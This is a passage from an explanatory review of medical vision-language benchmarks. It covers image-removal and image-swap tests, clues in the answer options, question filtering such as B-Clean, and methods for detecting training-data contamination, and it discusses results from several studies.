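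The wording of the prompt also affects scores. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks where the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They suspect that the model reasons differently when it assumes there is an image, and can then exploit patterns it otherwise would not. The warning may also just make it more cautious. In either case, warning the model makes questions appear more dependent on their images, which is why Pokrywka and colleagues gave no warning.

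In *MIRAGE*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large collection of four-option questions about chest X-rays, after removing all the images. On test questions that were not in this training set, the model scored higher than every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and more than ten percentage points above the radiologists' average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

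Since this model had no images, its whole score came from the text. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not evidence that a model can read chest X-rays. The other vision-language models may have reached their scores differently, because they had not necessarily trained on thousands of questions from the same collection. The result also doesn't transfer directly to board examinations, which offer far fewer questions from which to learn patterns in the text. The researchers write that they "do not claim that models never use images".

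### Journal image challenges

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran image-removal tests on image challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *JAMA*. These are multiple-choice questions with a short patient description and one or more images. The researchers also selected 175 of the *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. In many of these, the text only asks for the diagnosis. The table gives accuracy with images, then without them.

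| Model | 743 *NEJM* questions | 1,141 *JAMA* questions | 175 *NEJM* questions judged to need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

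GPT-5 scored higher on the *JAMA* questions without images than on the *NEJM* questions with them. The totals alone would suggest that it reads the *JAMA* images better, although most *JAMA* questions hardly test image reading. GPT-4o scored low on the *NEJM* questions because it often refused to answer when the image was missing. The test counts these refusals as errors, but a doctor would want the model to refuse.

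Random guessing would score 20% on the 175 selected questions, and four of the five models scored well above that without images. One example question asks only for the diagnosis and offers carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the photograph, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all chose dermatomyositis, the correct answer. The models may have memorized the question, or they may have learned which diseases tend to appear in such quizzes.

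These questions still depend on their images much more than the rest. Before correction for chance, GPT-5's mirage score is 57% on these questions and 84% on all the *NEJM* questions. After correction, its score on these questions is 38%. The clinicians evidently selected questions where the image matters, even if they could not rule out every clue in the text and options.

### What success without the image leaves open

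Gu and colleagues regard above-chance answers to these questions as a sign of shortcuts rather than medical understanding. That is plausible for questions with no history, but the interpretation needs more care for most board questions, because a history can legitimately suggest the diagnosis. Doctors read the request form before they look at the scan, and a head injury followed by a lucid interval should make them think of an epidural haematoma. If the history makes one diagnosis 80% likely, a good doctor who never received the scan would reasonably choose that diagnosis and be right four times out of five.

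A model that answers an image question from the history alone demonstrates clinical knowledge, but not the ability to combine it with image findings, which the question is supposed to measure. The fault then lies with the question or with whoever interprets the score, and not necessarily with the model.

It would help to know how doctors do without the images, but none of these studies tested that. If specialists also got 80% of a set of questions right from the text alone, a similar score from a model would need no special explanation. If they got 40%, the model would probably be using clues that have little to do with the patient. The Polish candidates and the radiologists in the chest X-ray comparison had the images, so their scores don't show how well doctors do without them.

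Success without an image also does not prove that the model ignores the image when it has one. When a model answers correctly with and without the image, it may have relied on the text alone, or it may have read the image and reached the same answer. More than half of GPT-5's answers to the Japanese image questions were correct both ways, and removing the image can't show how the model reached them.

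Questions where removing the image changes the result are more informative. GPT-5 was right with the image and wrong without it, or the reverse, on 30.3% of the Japanese questions. It got most of these right only with the image, although some of the changes may be random variation or refusals. On the 175 selected questions in the *NEJM* test, the four leading models gained 24 to 30 points from the images, which they could not have done if they had ignored them.

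### Swapping the image

Image substitution directly tests whether the image a model is given affects its answer. Gu and colleagues took 40 *NEJM* questions in which the correct answer depends closely on visible features. They left the text and options unchanged but replaced each image with one showing a disease from among the incorrect options, so that option became the correct answer instead. For the dermatomyositis question, for instance, they substituted images of endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria in turn.

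| Model | Original image | Substituted image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Gu and colleagues see the drop as evidence that models depend on learned associations between particular images and answers rather than on interpreting the images. But the same numbers are also strong evidence that the models used the images, because a model that ignored them would give the same answers before and after the swap. GPT-5 chose the original key 83.3% of the time before the swap, so if it had ignored the image, it would have chosen other options at most 16.7% of the time afterward. Instead, it chose the option that matched the new image 51.7% of the time. The new image must therefore have changed at least 35% of its answers. The same calculation gives at least 28% for Gemini 2.5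 Pro.

The wrong option a model chose can suggest why it failed. If it stuck to the original key, it may have relied on the text or remembered the question. If it chose a third option, it probably looked at the new image and misread it. The published examples include both kinds of error. GPT-5 still answered dermatomyositis when shown an image of porphyria. In another question, the original key was a malformation at the base of the skull, and the researchers substituted an image of a brain aneurysm. All five models answered Paget disease, which matched neither. The overall accuracies don't show how common each kind of error was.

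The substituted questions may also be harder. A journal chooses its image because it makes a good puzzle with a definite answer. Gu and colleagues found the replacements by searching for images of the same type and body part, and checked by hand that each one matched its disease. But a picture can match its label and still be a poor example of the disease, or look much like another disease among the answer options. They acknowledge that the replacements may differ in difficulty. Testing a group of doctors on both versions would measure the difference. If their accuracy also fell by 30 points, the models' drop would be little evidence of shortcuts.

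Substituting images is harder with longer questions. If the text describes a patient with a head injury and a lucid interval, a scan of a subdural haematoma contradicts part of the history, and the best answer is no longer clear. Researchers would need to rewrite the history or choose questions whose history fits several diagnoses equally well. They could also use a milder test and swap one scan for another of the same disease, which should leave the answer unchanged.

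### Questions with nothing but the image

Lu and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the image and removing the clinical text in their 208 questions from the first two years of an Australian medical degree. They left only the words needed to understand the task and told the models to use only visual features. On 16 November 2025 they put each question to four models three times in separate chats, and counted a model's response as correct only if all three answers were right.

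| Model | All 208 items | 115 short-answer items | 93 items with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 75.5% | 67.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Fast | 59.6% | 53.0% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 36.5% | 48.4% |
| Grok 4 | 34.6% | 27.0% | 44.1% |

Guessing explains very little of this. Even on a true-or-false question, the chance of guessing right three times in a row is only one in eight, and more than half of the items were short-answer questions with no options to choose from. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 67.8% on those items, which is good evidence that it can extract medical findings from images and is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models score well only because of clues in the text.

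Lu and colleagues did not repeat the questions without the images, so some answers may still have come from the remaining words. The questions also come from a single medical school. ChatGPT-5.1 did better when it only had to name a structure or feature (83.2%) than when it had to reason from the image to a diagnosis or a complication (68.2%).

The four models differed much more here than models usually do on questions with a full case description. ChatGPT-5.1 was 34 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 14 points on the image questions of the American radiology in-training examination. Counting an item only if the model answered it correctly three times may have widened the gap, since this penalises models whose answers vary. The text in board questions may also let models that read images poorly close much of the gap.

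## Clues in the answer options and attempts to remove them

Someone who has seen neither the stem nor the image can sometimes work out the correct answer from the options alone, as in the Polish question about the head CT. Researchers measure this with options-only accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly when given only the options. GPT-5.6's options-only accuracy on the text-only questions of Pokrywka and colleagues was 42.9%, about twice the chance level.

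Examiners knew about such clues long before language models could use them. In 2002, Thomas Haladyna, Steven Downing and Michael Rodriguez reviewed the published advice on writing multiple-choice questions, including how to avoid giving away the answer. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended that advice to medical questions with images and tested how much some of the clues help models.

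The most familiar clue is length. The correct answer tends to be longer because question writers add details to put it beyond dispute, which a distractor doesn't need. Absolute words such as "always" and "never" make a distractor easy to reject, because medicine has few rules without exceptions. If the stem asks for a diagnosis and two of the options are treatments, test-takers can rule those two out without medical knowledge. Absurd distractors also narrow the choice, and anyone who rejects two of them in a five-option item has a 33% chance of guessing correctly. The correct answer may also repeat an unusual word from the stem or be the only option that fits the stem grammatically.

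This invented item has four of these flaws. The stem reads: "A 68-year-old woman has had pain in her hip since a fall this morning. Her X-ray is attached. What is the diagnosis?"

| Option | First version | Clue | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bruising, because a simple fall never breaks a hip | Absolute claim | Fracture of the pubic ramus |
| B (key) | Displaced fracture of the femoral neck with shortening of the leg | Longest and most precise | Fracture of the femoral neck |
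| C | Hip replacement | A treatment, not a diagnosis | Fracture of the acetabulum |
| D | Asthma | Nothing to do with a fall | Fracture between the trochanters |

Nobody needs the X-ray to answer the first version, and most people would choose B without the stem too. The repaired options are all fractures that a fall can cause: at the front of the pelvis, in the narrow neck of the thigh bone, in the hip socket, and between the bony knobs just below the neck. Candidates now need the X-ray to tell which fracture the patient has. Accuracy without it may still be above 25%, because a broken femoral neck is more common after such a fall than a broken socket, but candidates who use this fact are relying on medical knowledge rather than the wording of the options.

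### Six datasets with parts of the question missing

Wang and colleagues examined 7,706 items from six datasets. Two are the image challenges of *NEJM* and *JAMA*, and a third comes from AMBOSS, a study platform for medical students and doctors. The other three are MedThinkVQA, whose cases often have several images; MedXpertQA-MM, which is expert-level; and the health and medicine part of MMMU, a university-level benchmark. Models answered each item in four settings. The table shows the average score for 13 configurations of open models from the MedGemma and Qwen families, and the scores of GPT-5.4.

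| What the model saw | Open models, average | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Image, stem and options | 62.63% | 73.3% |
| Stem and options (text-only) | 53.96% | 61.6% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 52.3% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 32.1% |

The paper's averages for the open models are hard to reconcile with its model-by-model figures, in which the 13 open models average only about 52% with all inputs and 28% with the answer options alone. The mismatch may arise because the main averages treat reasoning on and reasoning off as separate configurations. The four settings rank in the same order in both sets of figures.

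The average chance level is 22.1%, so by the main figures the options alone raised the score between seven and eight points above chance. Adding the stem raised it another 24 points. Much of that second gain may reflect legitimate use of the patient's history. The options-only gain is harder to justify, because a model given only the options has no information about the patient.

These models had not been specially trained to guess from the options. To find out how much information the options contain, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on nearly half a million sets of options with their correct answers. It scored 38.1% overall on 3,743 items that were not in its training data.

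| Dataset | Items in the audit | Chance level | Trained guesser, options only | Key is the single longest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedThinkVQA | 720 | 20.0% | 57.8% | 38.5% |
| *JAMA* | 1,621 | 25.0% | 51.7% | 32.1% |
| *NEJM* | 1,007 | 20.0% | 34.5% | 22.3% |
| MMMU, health and medicine | 1,712 | 26.0% | 33.9% | 15.1% |
| AMBOSS | 646 | 17.2% | 33.0% | 13.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 20.0% | 26.5% | 14.8% |

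The guesser gained most on MedThinkVQA and *JAMA*, the two datasets where the correct answer stands out most often by its length. Always choosing the longest option would score at least 38.5% on MedThinkVQA, nearly twice the chance level. Length can't explain everything, because the guesser also did well on AMBOSS, where the correct answer is seldom the single longest option. The guesser may also have learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in a dataset, and rewording the options would not remove that clue.

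### Removing one clue at a time

An item can contain a clue that no model uses, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 remove a single clue from each selected item and told it to preserve the medical content and the correct answer. They compared the answers of 17 model configurations on the original and edited items, with 20 runs of each version. Medical reviewers checked 150 of the edited items, found 142 valid, and had minor concerns about the other eight.

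To remove the length clue, GPT-5.4 lengthened one or two distractors in 306 items whose correct answer had been the longest option, and average accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. In 101 items, it reworded distractors that absolute terms had made implausible, and accuracy fell by 3.50 points. In another 101 items, the correct answer stood out because it was the only option that specified something like a location, a direction or the target of a procedure. Giving other options a similar form, or rewording the correct answer, lowered accuracy by 4.77 points.

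The length edit removes the clue but also makes a distractor the longest option, so a model that favours long options becomes more likely to choose a wrong answer. After the edit, the models chose the lengthened distractors 9.47 points more often and the untouched ones 2.87 points less often. But when the researchers shortened the key instead and showed the models only the options, the models chose the key 6.79 points less often, so the effect does not depend on making a distractor more attractive.

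GPT-5.4, the most accurate model in the four-setting test, lost only 1.8, 1.4 and 0.5 points on the three kinds of edit, all small enough to be due to chance. MedGemma-27B lost 9.3 points on the length edits, and the second-smallest Qwen3.5 model lost 10.7. Stronger models may depend less on such clues, although GPT-5.4 also wrote the edits, which might have given it an advantage.

These effects are also small across a whole benchmark. A loss of 6.58 points on 306 items is about 20 correct answers, or a quarter of a point on all 7,706 items. Even if accuracy fell by as much on all 1,664 items in which the correct answer is the single longest option, the total would fall by only 1.4 points. Careful wording is worth the effort, but models would still keep most of the 53.96% they score without images.

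Some clues are in the image itself. Wang and colleagues removed arrows, circles and similar marks from the images of 200 items. This made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's score but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's by 3.55 points. In 65 cases, text inside the image revealed the correct answer or came close to it. One question asked about a foreign body on an abdominal X-ray, and the image showed the brand name of the correct answer, a filter for a large vein. Removing social details such as occupation or ethnicity from 302 stems changed average accuracy very little, but such details can still mislead a model. In one text-only test, GPT-5.4-mini correctly diagnosed sarcoidosis, then switched to tuberculosis when the researchers added that the patient was uninsured and had little money.

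### Shuffled options and borrowed distractors

Gu and colleagues also changed the answer options of the 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians had judged to need their images. They first reordered the options. Without images, accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% for GPT-5, from 37.7% to 31.4% for o3 and from 37.1% to 33.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%.

Gu and colleagues interpret the falls as evidence that the models rely on the format of the options, but think the rise may be random variation. For GPT-5, the fall was ten questions and the rise was eight, so it is hard to treat only the fall as a real effect. Every model did worse without images, which is some evidence that the effect is real, though the results are not independent because all the models answered the same 175 questions.

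Gu and colleagues replaced the distractors one by one with options from unrelated questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20.0%, the chance level. If the model had simply preferred diagnoses that are popular in such quizzes, it should still have favoured the correct answer over some of the borrowed options. The clue therefore seems to have been in the original options as a group. When distractors are written to resemble the correct answer, a model can use that resemblance to identify it. A model may also recognise the group of options from a question in its training data.

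With images, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9%. The model and the images had not changed, so nearly 25 points of accuracy depended on how tempting the distractors were. This is another reason to compare scores from different examinations carefully.

Gu and colleagues also replaced a single distractor with "Unknown". Although "Unknown" would have been the honest answer without the image, accuracy rose by five to eight points. Much of this gain could come from having one fewer option, since random guessing among four options instead of five already adds five points.

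### When none of the options is right

A model that can identify the right answer should reject the other options when that answer is removed. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", a technique that *None of the Others* (2025) had applied to general examination questions shortly before. Their questions came from MedQA and had no images. Of 100 altered questions, they kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

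In tests from March and April 2025, the two reasoning models' scores fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns more than their original scores suggest.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the altered questions are also harder. A model can answer the original question by picking the best of several options, but to answer the altered one it has to decide that every remaining option is bad enough to reject. In medicine that judgment is often debatable, which may be why 32 of the 100 questions were left out of the test. When "None of the above" was correct, most of the models tested in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) chose it less than half the time.

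People also find questions difficult when the correct answer is "none of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that model accuracy on general benchmarks fell from about 63% to 28.5% on such questions, and it draws a parallel with human test-takers. A fair human comparison is hard to arrange because the new option is correct every time, and a person would soon see the pattern, whereas a model that receives each question separately cannot. For this reason, *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) did not include a human test of its modified questions.

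Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, ran a similar test with images, though they used questions about pathology slides rather than examination items. SlideChat, a model made for such slides, originally answered 74.8% of 1,227 questions correctly. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, it scored below the 40.7% that would come from always choosing the most common answer letter. SlideChat is an extreme case, because it scored almost the same with the slides removed. No study appears to have tried this replacement of the correct option on board questions with images.

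### The same questions without options

Removing the options altogether has a larger effect. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 text-only questions in September 2026, first with the options and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. Larger models outscored smaller ones from the same developers by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them, so the options had made the gap look smaller than it was.

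Some of the loss comes from the conversion. One question asks which statement about a molar tooth is true, which nobody can answer without seeing the statements. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the key, so a defensible answer that differed from the key would count as wrong. A veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts, which suggests that the model applied the key consistently, but not that the key contained the only good answers.

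Other text-based results differ widely by subject. In *ROUNDS* (2026), the average accuracy of seven models on a set of dermatology cases fell from 79.7% to 44.3% when the answer options were removed. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 54 percentage points on those cases but by only 16.6 on MedQA.

Fewer studies use images. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) reports results on CareQA-Vision, a set of medicine and nursing questions with images. The paper's own 72-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% on the multiple-choice questions and 49.6% on the open ones. The published percentages are consistent with 165 multiple-choice questions and 272 open ones, so the two formats did not cover exactly the same items and the gap is not purely an effect of the answer options.

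The format can also affect which model ranks first. *PathOPEN* (2026) compares six models on questions about pathology images. Patho-R1 ranked first on multiple-choice questions and fifth on open ones, while LLaVA-Med ranked fifth on multiple-choice questions and second on open ones. The rank correlation between the two formats was 0.20 across three datasets and 0.54 on PathOPEN alone. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the two rankings may be much more similar than these figures suggest. Open answers were scored by word overlap with a reference answer, which can penalise correct answers that use different words.

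### Doctors also rule things out

One defence of multiple-choice scores is that elimination is a normal part of medicine. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain considers several causes and tries to exclude the dangerous ones, and exam candidates cross out options they know to be wrong. If this counts as competence in people, it seems unfair to call it a trick in a model.

The defence of elimination is convincing when the model rejects options on medical grounds. Rejecting a fracture of the hip socket because the socket looks intact on the X-ray requires reading the image and applying clinical knowledge, which is what the question is meant to test. GPT-5 may have done something similar when it reached 90.9% with borrowed distractors and images. But a model can also reject an option because it contains the word "never", which requires no image or clinical knowledge. In the options-only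 setting, the model has no patient findings it could use to exclude an option.

Doctors may also use clues in the wording, and comparisons with models depend on how much they do. The two physicians who tried the Glianorex questions did far worse than the models, which suggests that doctors benefit less from these clues, but two people are too few to settle this. Having a group of doctors answer the same items in all four of Wang and colleagues' settings would show how much of the options-only accuracy is specific to models.

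Elimination is also less reliable in a clinic than in an examination, where one of the options is guaranteed to be correct. A doctor has to draw up the list of possible diagnoses, and the last one left may be wrong. The results with "None of the other answers" are therefore relevant to patients, even though people also find those questions hard. A model that always picks the least bad option is useful only if someone else has made sure that the right diagnosis is on the list.

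### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Researchers can also discard questions that models answer correctly without the image, instead of repairing them. *MIRAGE* calls its version of this method B-Clean. Every model in the comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then remove each question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the rest with images. The table shows each model's accuracy on three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

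| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (general) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The researchers point out that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but in both cases only second and third place swapped. The two models were about one or two points apart after cleaning, and with around 500 questions, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

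B-Clean also removes good questions. Suppose a model can only guess at random on 1,000 five-option items when it can't see the images. If three models guess independently, the chance that at least one answers a given item correctly is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. B-Clean would therefore remove about 488 good items with three models, and about 893 with ten.

Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 of the original MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and about 56 of those were among the 240 that remained. It therefore got about 661 of the discarded questions right with images, but only 335 without them. So at least 326 of the discarded questions were ones it got right only with the image. They were discarded because GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered them correctly without it. On the remaining 240 questions, all three models did about as well as random guessing.

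### Why a score can fall below chance

Wang and colleagues also built a smaller set of 1,000 items, likewise called MedQA-MM, from three of their six datasets. They scored 4,432 candidates for difficulty and dependence on the image, repaired or filtered out shortcuts, and kept 22.6%. On these items, average text-only accuracy is 5.21% and options-only accuracy is 12.33%. The paper links to a dataset page but states that licences and image rights must be checked before any public release.

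Both figures are well below the chance level, which is at least 20% in each of the three source datasets. The likely reason is that the selection favoured items that models had already got wrong. In the example with 1,000 items, the three models have a recorded accuracy of 0% without images on the 512 that remain, although the wording of those items is unchanged. If the models guessed again, they would score about 20%. Removing every clue from an item cannot push accuracy below chance, because a model with no information still guesses right about one time in five. Refusals can, as they did for GPT-4o on the *NEJM* questions, but only about 2% of the answers in the wider audit were unusable.

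Selecting items that models answered incorrectly also favours items whose text points to a wrong answer. This may help explain why accuracy on the 1,000 items was higher when models received only the image and options (28.47%) than when they also received the stem (26.59%). GPT-5.6 classified 32 of 300 sampled errors as cases where the stem had overridden decisive evidence in the image. Such items test whether a model relies on the image when the history is misleading, but they are not representative of board questions or of patients.

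Faulty items are also more likely to survive filtering, because a model that gives the medically correct answer fails an item with a wrong key. Medical experts sorted 70 errors on MedQA-MM by main cause and attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the item or its data. The same risk appears in the text-only questions of Nananukul and Kejriwal. All twelve models missed 107 of these questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 of the 107. It did so for only 60 of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed.

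Filtering distorts rankings most when a model used to filter the items is compared with one that was not. For example, two equally good models that can each read half of the images in a set of five-option items and guess on the rest would both score 60%. Suppose researchers then remove every item the first model gets right without the image. If that model repeats its earlier guesses whenever it can't read an image, all of those guesses are now wrong, and it scores 50%. The second model's guesses did not affect which items were removed, so it still scores about 60%, a ten-point lead due entirely to the filtering.

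A later model usually has this advantage over the models used as filters, so some of its lead would wrongly look like progress. *MIRAGE* therefore warns against comparing the B-Clean scores of models used in the cleaning with those of models that were not. Repeating the cleaning with each new model would make the comparison fairer, but the question set would shrink each time and older scores would no longer apply.

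It would be better to filter the items with one group of models and compare a different group. Testing models from outside the first group on the remaining items, without images, could also show whether the filtering worked. A score near chance means few usable clues are left, a clearly higher score means the filters missed some, and a clearly lower score means many of the remaining items are misleading.

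## Questions the model may have seen before

A model that learned the answer to a question in training can easily get it right, even if the question has good distractors and would normally require the image. Such contamination is one possible reason for GPT-4o's lead on the SANS questions. Developers of leading models rarely disclose their training data, so researchers mostly have to infer contamination from the models' answers.

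### Items, paraphrases, images and style

In the simplest case, the training data contain the exact question with its answer. A model trained on the Polish head CT question with answer E marked could choose E even if it had learned nothing about haematomas. Suppose a share *f* of the questions leaked with their answers, the model gets all of them right, and its accuracy on the others is *a*. Its score is then *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*, which is *f*(1 − *a*) too high. If *a* is 70%, a leak of 10% of the questions adds three percentage points. Training on a question without its answer helps less, because the model still has to work out the answer.

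Paraphrases and discussions of examination questions are harder to judge. A text counts as contamination only if it shows how to answer a particular item. Candidates write down questions from memory and argue about them online, and those texts can reveal the keyed answer. A textbook passage on torn arteries also answers the head CT question, but examinations are supposed to reward learning from textbooks.

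Examiners also reuse questions. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) note in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* that questions recur, sometimes slightly changed, in successive editions of the LEK, the licensing exam for Polish medical graduates. A model that had memorised old exams would probably do well on the next one too, so its score would predict future exam results fairly well but would be poor evidence of medical ability.

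A newly written question can use an image that was already published. For *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, researchers wrote 33 radiology questions in German and took the images for six of them from Radiopaedia, an open website of teaching cases. If a model's training data included those cases, it may reproduce the diagnosis published with the image.

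A question's text can also leak into training data without its image. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, tested twelve models on five general benchmarks and traced some of the contamination to the language model's text-only training. A model may have memorized such a question without ever processing its image, and an image-removal test cannot distinguish its memorized answers from answers based on clues in the wording.

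A model can learn an examination's style even if none of the test questions leaked into its training data. In *MIRAGE*, a text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions beat radiologists on other questions from the same collection.

| What the training data contain | What the score no longer supports | What it may still support |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item with its key | Any claim about ability or about new questions | Nothing beyond these items |
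| A paraphrase or discussion that gives away the key | Claims about ability | Results on later papers that reuse the question |
| The same image with its diagnosis | Claims about reading new images | Knowledge that the question tests beyond the diagnosis |
| Other questions in the same style | Claims about work outside the examination, and comparisons with doctors | Results on further questions from the same source |

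### Looking for traces

Researchers often check whether a model has seen exam questions before by comparing its scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. A lower score on the newer questions suggests that the model saw some of the older ones during training. But the newer questions may be harder, which would also lower the score, or easier, which could hide a drop. The newer exam may also include reused questions, and developers can update a model after its stated cutoff.

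Researchers can also give a model the beginning of an item and ask for the rest. A word-for-word continuation is strong evidence that the model has seen the item, but failure to produce one is little evidence that it hasn't. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets, and this method then recovered at most 1% of the items they tested. Developers also train models not to reproduce copyrighted text, so a model may withhold an item it has memorized. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 often declined to complete test items that the June version had completed.

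Another test is to name the dataset in the prompt. In *MIRAGE*, Gemini 3 Pro answered more MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images when the prompt named the dataset. The researchers suspect both leaked test items and learned patterns. This test can't distinguish between them, because the name may only cue the kind of answer that tends to be right. The main tests also named the datasets, which may have raised some of the accuracies without images.

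Altering test questions can reveal whether a model has seen paraphrases of them, which a search for exact wording misses. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that models trained on reworded test questions scored high on the originals and lower on altered versions. As with swapped images, a lower score is convincing evidence of exposure only if the altered questions are no harder than the originals.

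Researchers can look for signs that an open model trained on a dataset file by shuffling the questions, since such a model may predict them slightly better in their published order. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, compared the published order with 10,000 shuffled ones. On 4,999 questions from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a collection of medical image questions, all five general and medical models they tested showed the effect, but BLIP-2, an older model with no known training on such questions, did not. On PathVQA, BLIP-2 showed it too, so the likely cause there was how the dataset groups its questions.

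The comparison with BLIP-2, which cannot have seen the questions, also showed that two other detectors were unreliable, because they flagged it much as they flagged the medical models. Without this control, Xu and colleagues would have reported contamination that probably wasn't there.

The researchers also searched for leaked images by comparing SLAKE's test images with 1.85 million figures from medical articles. The software flagged 20 SLAKE images as extremely similar to a published figure. When the researchers looked at the pairs, 19 showed the same view of different patients and one might have been a true copy. Chest X-rays look so alike that a person has to check each match, and such a search can only find copies in the collection it covers.

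### The Data Contamination Quiz

Golchin and Surdeanu designed their quiz for models whose training data and internal probabilities are secret. It rests on the assumption that a model which has seen a text can pick it out from versions with a few words changed. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes four versions of each test item, replacing words with synonyms but keeping the meaning and sentence structure. "A head CT scan of a patient after trauma" might become "a head CT scan of a patient following injury".
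2. The tested model receives the four versions as options A to D, with "none of the provided options" as E, and must say which one comes from the dataset. The original is missing, so its choices show which letters it favours regardless of content.
3. The researchers replace one version with the original, at a letter that the model chose less than a fifth of the time. They repeat the quiz for every such letter.
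4. The highest share of originals that the model identifies in any of these rounds is the maximum contamination. The minimum corrects this share for the model's habit of choosing that letter.

The correction is Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of originals identified and *p*ₑ is how often the model chose the same letter when the original was missing. For example, GPT-4 never chose B in the second step for 100 items from a collection of news articles, so *p*ₑ is 0. With the originals at B, it chose B 88 times, so both the minimum and the maximum are 88%.

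The quiz did well when the true level of contamination was known. After the training on 1,000 items, it estimated contamination at 66% to 87% in samples made up entirely of those items, and at 0% to 5% in samples that contained none of them. But a model probably remembers items it has just trained on better than a question that appeared once in a vast collection of web pages.

### The quiz on Polish board questions

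Pokrywka and colleagues gave the quiz to five of their models, using only the text of the questions.

| Model | 480 text-only questions | 286 image questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bielik-11B | 16.9–27.1% | 15.4–29.0% |
| LLaVA-PLLuM-12B | 14.4–24.4% | 11.2–22.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3–11.5% | 10.9–11.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.03–16.7% | 0.07–22.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 17.4–22.9% | 7.7–18.5% |

The two minimums, 0.03% and 0.07%, are probably misprints for 3% and 7%. Neither minimum is possible as printed, because a single answer among 480 or 286 questions changes the result by at least 0.2 percentage points.

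Pokrywka and colleagues call this contamination negligible, even though the values reach 29%. Lasik and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such values reflect real contamination. They ran the quiz on the Polish graduate examinations in medicine and dentistry from 2015, 2020 and 2026, with 200 questions from each year. The 2026 questions were too new to have leaked, yet the values were about as high as for the older ones. A text-only Bielik model scored 17.0–24.5% on the 2015 questions and 12.5–23.5% on the 2026 questions. Llama 3.3 scored 17.5–18.0% and 13.5–18.0%, respectively.

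Most of the values for the board questions could therefore be background noise. Nobody has established why the background is so much higher than the 0% to 5% that Golchin and Surdeanu found. Synonyms may sound unnatural in Polish medical text, which would make the original wording stand out, and some of the 2026 questions may have been reused. A background of 10% or 20% could easily hide a leak of a few per cent. Pokrywka and colleagues could check for a leak by splitting their results by year, since their questions run from 2023 to 2026.

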